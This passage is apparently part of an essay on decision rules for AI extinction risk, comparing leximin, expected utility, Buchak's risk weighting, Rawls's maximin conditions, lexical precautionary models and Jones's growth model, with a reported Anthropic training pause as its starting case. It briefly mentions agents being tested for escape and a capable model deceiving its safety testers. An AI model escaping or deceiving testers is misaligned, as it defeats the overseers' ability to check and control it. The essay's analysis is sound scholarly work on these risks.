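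On 30 November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. He said the delay was not a response to an incident, and he considered six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

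UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help create its successors, and it may lengthen that wait later. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure.

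Both companies' conditions for continuing concerned security and progress on safety. OpenAI tested whether its agents could escape, which is easier to find out in 11 days than whether alignment is easy. Short pauses also add little exposure to other hazards, so they avoid the main drawback of the staged plan. But when one company pauses, its competitors can continue, whereas a pause in the four-state example stops everyone.

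Neither company used a worst-case rule to explain its decision. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the clearest account of the reasoning, quoting Amodei as calling a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. Leximin would not count the benefits alongside the dangers in this way.

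Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping in that case doesn't require a worst-case rule, though it resembles one. If building led to extinction in every state and pausing led to survival in some, pausing would dominate building, and every rule that satisfies admissibility would select pausing.

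## Whether a one-off choice for all of civilization justifies a lexical rule

A lexical rule, such as leximin, gives one consideration absolute priority over others. One defence of such a rule appeals to the fact that humanity can go extinct only once:

1. The reason to maximize expected value is that it gives the best average result over many choices.
2. A choice that could end humanity has no long run, because nobody makes any choices after extinction.
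3. Therefore, people facing such a choice may look at the worst outcomes first, or even must do so.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, and both premises are weaker than they seem. Even if the premises are true, they remove one reason to maximize expected value without giving people a reason to choose leximin over, say, MINthenMAX, which works just as well in a single choice.

### Whether expected value depends on repetition

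In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) compares two bets on a coin. One pays $10 for heads and nothing for tails, and the other pays $4 either way. Over a thousand tosses, the first bet almost certainly pays about $5,000 and the second pays exactly $4,000. Someone who bets only once might sensibly take the $4.

Averages are a good guide to repeated bets, but the standard arguments for expected utility don't depend on repetition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern imagined a person who ranks all lotteries consistently and meets two further conditions. Under continuity in probabilities, however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be worth taking. Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which of the two ranks higher. They proved that such a person, even one who plays each lottery only once, ranks lotteries by expected utility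 for some way of assigning utilities to outcomes. Savage also derived the probabilities from people's preferences, again without assuming repetition. Anyone who abandons expected utility for one-off choices therefore has to reject at least one of these conditions.

One might object that an event that happens only once has no probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who followed Savage in treating people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that we can infer such probabilities from anyone's choices, even from a dog's, but that this doesn't make them a sound basis for policy. He asks how anyone could tell whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10 per cent or 60 per cent.

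This is a fair complaint about unsupported numbers, but it has little to do with repetition. Someone who draws one ball from each of a thousand urns without knowing what colours they contain repeats the choice many times and still doesn't know the odds.

Buchak offers the one-shot argument more help, because she rejects independence. Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality*, argues that rational people may care about "global" properties of an option, such as its worst outcome. Her alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. List an option's utilities from worst to best as u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The option is worth

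u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where r turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a half chance of an improvement gets only a quarter of the weight.

In Buchak's example, a person has a 10 per cent chance of success as a musician, worth 10, or a 99 per cent chance of success as a lawyer, worth 1. Failure at either is worth 0. Expected utility favors music by 1 to 0.99. If the probabilities are instead weighted by r(p) = p², law comes out ahead by 0.98 to 0.1. Buchak thinks both choices are reasonable, and that such differences in attitude to risk matter most when people choose once, since repetition removes most of the risk.

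A one-off choice leaves more room for caution, but Buchak thinks maximin goes too far. Maximin gives a weight of 0 to every probability below 1, so it ignores any chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Buchak speculates that the most cautious reasonable person gives the worse half of the outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half, which corresponds roughly to the risk function r(p) = p^2.5.

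Even this person is far from following a lexical rule. Suppose that building carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and otherwise leads to flourishing, while pausing carries a 1 per cent risk and otherwise leads to stagnation. If extinction is worth 0, building has the higher expected utility when flourishing is worth more than 1.1 times as much as stagnation. For Buchak's most cautious person, the figure is about 1.27. If we give absolute priority to reducing the probability of extinction, we must pause however valuable flourishing is.

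Buchak has a better argument for caution. She argues that when we choose for other people without knowing their attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. For example, a driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to arrive late because of repairs.

She applies this to climate policy. Suppose unrestricted emissions carry a 5 per cent chance of drastic warming, worth −10,000 to future people, and otherwise bring a benefit of 500. Limiting emissions reduces the chance to 1 per cent but removes the benefit. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected utility, at −25 compared with −100. With r(p) = p^2.5, limiting emissions has the higher risk-weighted expected utility, at about −250 compared with −760.

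A choice about extinction also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them, so the argument seems to carry over, at least for people alive now. It is harder to apply to later generations, because if humanity goes extinct they will never exist and so can't have a complaint. In either case, the argument supports giving bad outcomes more weight but not absolute priority.

Defenders of leximin usually start from ignorance of the probabilities instead. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that a dislike of risk is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities.

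### How one-off risks add up

Humanity has faced more than one choice that might have ended it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that the physicists who prepared the first nuclear test in 1945 went ahead without having entirely ruled out that it would ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and judged this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable".

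*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on LessWrong, compares taking a series of extinction risks to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. The chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about 1 in 80 million. The post concludes that people must stop accepting extinction risks now, because anyone willing to accept one more can always find a reason to put off stopping.

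Small risks can accumulate in the same way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter", and gives his own as 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

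This series differs from Buchak's coin tosses because the first loss ends it. Suppose each gamble has a 2 per cent chance of extinction and otherwise makes the future 5 per cent more valuable. Each gamble multiplies the expected value of the future by 0.98 × 1.05, or 1.029, so someone who maximizes expected value accepts every time. After a hundred gambles, the expected value has risen more than seventeenfold, but the chance that anyone is still alive is only 13 per cent. The average is high because the few futures in which people survive are so valuable.

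Long-run averages therefore offer no reassurance here, as the one-shot argument concludes, but the argument gives the wrong reason. The difficulty comes from repeating the gamble, and it arises only if the future's value can grow without limit. If that value has a ceiling, the possible gains eventually become too small to justify a 2 per cent risk, and someone who maximizes expected value stops gambling.

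The accumulation argument doesn't show that people should refuse every risk, either, since the total risk stays limited if the individual risks shrink quickly enough. A commenter on the post adds that a successful AI might protect humanity from later risks, so it would not be just one more risk of the same kind. The post accepts this as an exception if AI lowers the overall risk of extinction, and allows another for avoiding fates worse than extinction.

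A pause with a constant yearly risk also means taking a risk repeatedly, so accumulated risk counts against both building repeatedly and pausing forever. Buchak recommends evaluating whole paths of choices instead of each choice in isolation. This seems right, and it doesn't require a lexical rule.

### Rawls's conditions when no option is safe

Rawls did not think high stakes were enough to justify maximin. In *A Theory of Justice* he called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Sunstein quotes the three features that make it plausible:

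- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares "very little, if anything", for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes "that one can hardly accept".

Rawls said that these features work best in combination. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) turns them into a version of the precautionary principle. In his example, which Sunstein reports, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds and don't much care about the extra $50, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot. Gardiner concludes that people should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic.

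Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilizing emissions, though large, is manageable. Sunstein doubts that the cost is manageable, because much higher energy prices could cause unemployment and poverty. He also objects that the principle is almost trivial when its conditions do hold, since everyone should pay a dollar to avoid a possible catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that practices from navigation match them better.

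The choice between building and pausing only partly meets Rawls's condition about probabilities, because people aren't completely ignorant of them. Sunstein calls such cases bounded uncertainty, in which we might know only that a risk lies between 1 and 5 per cent. He thinks complete ignorance is rare in regulation.

Rawls's condition that people care very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum fails altogether when both options might end in extinction. He had in mind someone who can secure a satisfactory minimum and has little reason to gamble for more. Here the guaranteed minimum is extinction, so people would meet the condition only if they cared very little about anything better, including their own survival.

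Both options could end in extinction, so the condition about intolerable outcomes holds but gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Rawls's conditions fit better when the options share a danger that people can ignore. In the earlier example with shelters, a vacuum phase transition kills everyone whatever humanity does. If we ignore that state, pausing guarantees stagnation, while building leads to either extinction or flourishing. Someone who finds stagnation satisfactory and can't estimate the odds then meets all three conditions and has a good reason to pause. Leximin also favors pausing, but so do discrimin and the protective criterion, which never count extinctions.

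In the original four-state example, leximin has to cancel an extinction in one state against an extinction in another. That requires symmetry between states, which Rawls's conditions do not support. Leximin then compares flourishing with stagnation. Neither is intolerable, so there is nothing left to be cautious about. If the next-worst outcomes are instead disempowerment and tyranny, there is again no satisfactory minimum to secure. The conditions therefore support leximin's second step only in special cases, and never because of the counting that distinguishes leximin from the protective criterion.

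Sunstein would break the tie differently. He suggests that people without probabilities should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. If two options have similar downsides and one has a far better upside, he recommends that one. His approach would favor building if flourishing is much better than stagnation, but it is close to MINthenMAX and shares its fault of ignoring how many states lead to extinction.

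### Lexical utilities for the precautionary principle

Bartha and DesRoches proposed a different lexical rule in 2021, to give the precautionary principle a precise form. As Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, explains it, every outcome has two utilities. The first, u₁, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. Averaging each over the states, weighted by their probabilities, gives every option two expected utilities, EU₁ and EU₂. Option b ranks above option a if

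EU₁(b) > EU₁(a), or EU₁(b) = EU₁(a) and EU₂(b) > EU₂(a).

Since EU₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe, the rule first minimizes that probability, as maxipok does, and then breaks ties by maximizing ordinary expected utility.

The tie-breaker is less pessimistic than leximin's. Suppose extinction is the only catastrophe, and set u₂ at 0 for tyranny, 1 for stagnation and 2 for flourishing:

| | Extinction | Tyranny | Stagnation | Flourishing | EU₂, leaving out extinction |
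|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 10% | 4% | 0% | 86% | 1.72 |
| Pausing | 10% | 3% | 87% | 0% | 0.87 |

The lexical utility rule selects building. Upward lexicographic dominance, the version of leximin that uses probabilities, selects pausing because tyranny is one percentage point less likely with a pause.

Bartha and DesRoches's rule satisfies all the usual axioms of expected utility except continuity. They defend it by arguing that when the stakes are high and nobody can specify the probabilities and utilities precisely, a simple lexical model may give better results in practice than an elaborate calculation. Stefánsson accepts that this may be true, but finds it "very hard to believe" that absolute priority is correct in theory.

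The difficulty is that the rule requires any sacrifice, however large, for even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. It selects a policy that lowers the probability of extinction from 10 per cent to 9.999999 per cent even if that policy leaves the survivors in permanent poverty. Leximin gives the same unlimited priority to avoiding extinction in one more listed state, however far-fetched the state.

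Stefánsson objects that any threshold for catastrophe makes tiny differences decisive. Suppose a government counts some number of intensive-care patients as a catastrophe. If its experts predict at most one patient fewer than that number, a large enough economic gain can justify avoiding a lockdown. If an unreliable expert then suggests that the number might reach the threshold, no economic gain can justify avoiding one. A vague threshold doesn't help, because it allows the same kind of cycle as a tolerance for near-ties. The government could accept a series of policies that each trade one more patient for more money, yet prefer the first policy to the last. If it instead forbids any choice whose status is unclear, it may have no permissible option left.

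The objection also applies to extinction once probabilities are involved, even though there is a real difference between everyone dying and almost everyone dying. Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, the biochemist Otto Rössler and others warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. Stefánsson thinks they were almost certainly wrong, but that nobody could be absolutely sure. If the collider made extinction even slightly more likely, the rule would forbid switching it on, whatever its benefits.

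If we ignore risks below some minimum probability, a second dissenting professor might push the estimate just above that minimum and make the collider impermissible. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic has the same weakness, and Sunstein notes that calling a threat unrealistic already requires a judgment of probability. Someone applying leximin under complete ignorance can't make that judgment, so if "the collider destroys the world" is possible, it counts as an extinction state like any other.

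Häggström points out that crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, just as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. Under a strictly lexical rule, people would have to compare such chances even to decide when to cross.

### The opposite problem of expected value

Maximizing expected value can lead to equally strange conclusions when outcomes have no upper limit on their value. Someone who follows this rule would give up almost anything for a tiny probability of a vast gain, which philosophers call fanaticism. For any probability p above 0 and any certain benefit v, a chance p of a gain greater than v/p has a higher expected value than the benefit.

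Häggström shows how quickly expected deaths grow when future people are counted. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including the 10¹⁶ future people in one of Bostrom's estimates raises that to 10 billion. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which include settling other galaxies, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ can yield trillions of expected deaths. Häggström gives the figure of 8,000 serious weight but doesn't think such a calculation can settle what is permissible by itself.

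Fanaticism can also favor taking the risk. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models a society that trades economic growth from AI against extinction. The answer depends mainly on γ, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Utility from consumption c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

or ū + log c when γ is 1. Death is worth 0, and ū is a constant that Jones sets so that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption.

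In the simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. Society should use AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of growth to risk. When γ is 1, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one third. When γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is 5 and society should never start.

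In the fuller model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk that society should accept, assuming an effective discount rate of 1 per cent before counting mortality. A "singularity" here means that consumption becomes infinite immediately.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
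|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, and society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a clear case of fanaticism. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Infinite consumption then raises utility only from 6 to 7, which would justify an extinction risk of at most one seventh. Ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain without AI, which lowers the limit to 7.1 per cent.

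People also gain from longer lives, so a ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't always lead to caution. If AI halves the death rate and society discounts the future very little, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent even when γ is 3. Jones reaches this result partly by treating a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. He acknowledges that many people would disagree and that this could justify lower limits.

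Leximin and expected utility differ most in how they respond to a change in what AI is compared with. Like Bostrom's simplest model, Jones's includes no separate extinction risk without AI, so maximin and leximin would again reject AI however small its risk. Suppose instead that going without AI carried a one-off 5 per cent risk of extinction, which a successful AI would remove. Maximin would then rank the two options equally, because both could end in extinction. Expected utility would need only an adjustment to the acceptable risk from AI, which would rise from 4.9 to about 9.7 per cent with γ at 2 and 10 per cent growth.

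Jones also leaves out waiting while safety research lowers the risk. *The AI Dilemma*, a forum post that summarizes and extends a later version of the model, adds this option and ordinary growth without AI. In one case, allowing for ordinary growth shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15. A six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk by a tenth or a twentieth is worthwhile only for some values of γ and the discount rate.

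Under expected utility with a ceiling, a tiny probability of extinction can't outweigh everything else, because the loss is finite, and neither can a tiny probability of a wonderful future. But people still have to decide where to set the ceiling and how much value to place on longer lives, and Jones's table shows how much the result depends on those decisions.

### Häggström's case for restraint

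Häggström's argument against the race to build advanced AI doesn't rely on a lexical rule. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, at a 1 per cent risk of killing the passenger and two family members. Any sane passenger would refuse. He argues that AI companies have a stronger duty to hold back than the driver does, because they risk everyone's life, have no reliable estimate of the risk, and haven't asked for permission.

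He accepts that some risks are small enough to take, and mentions 10^(−30) as an obvious example. He doesn't give his own Faust parameter but puts it far below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10 per cent. Others may dispute that figure, but he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He thinks their safety tests can't show this, because no set of tests can cover every situation and a capable model might deceive the testers.

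In the taxi example, unlike the four-state example, the passengers can wait safely for the bridge to come down. If waiting were also deadly, they would need to compare the two risks, and refusing would no longer be the obvious choice. Aaronson accepts a 2 per cent risk because he thinks other dangers threaten humanity anyway and AI might help with them.

This difference does less to weaken Häggström's point about consent, which he also raised against Bostrom. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't want to give every person a veto, because that would stop almost any large project. A long pause would also expose people to dangers they hadn't chosen, so the same standard should apply to a government that imposed one.
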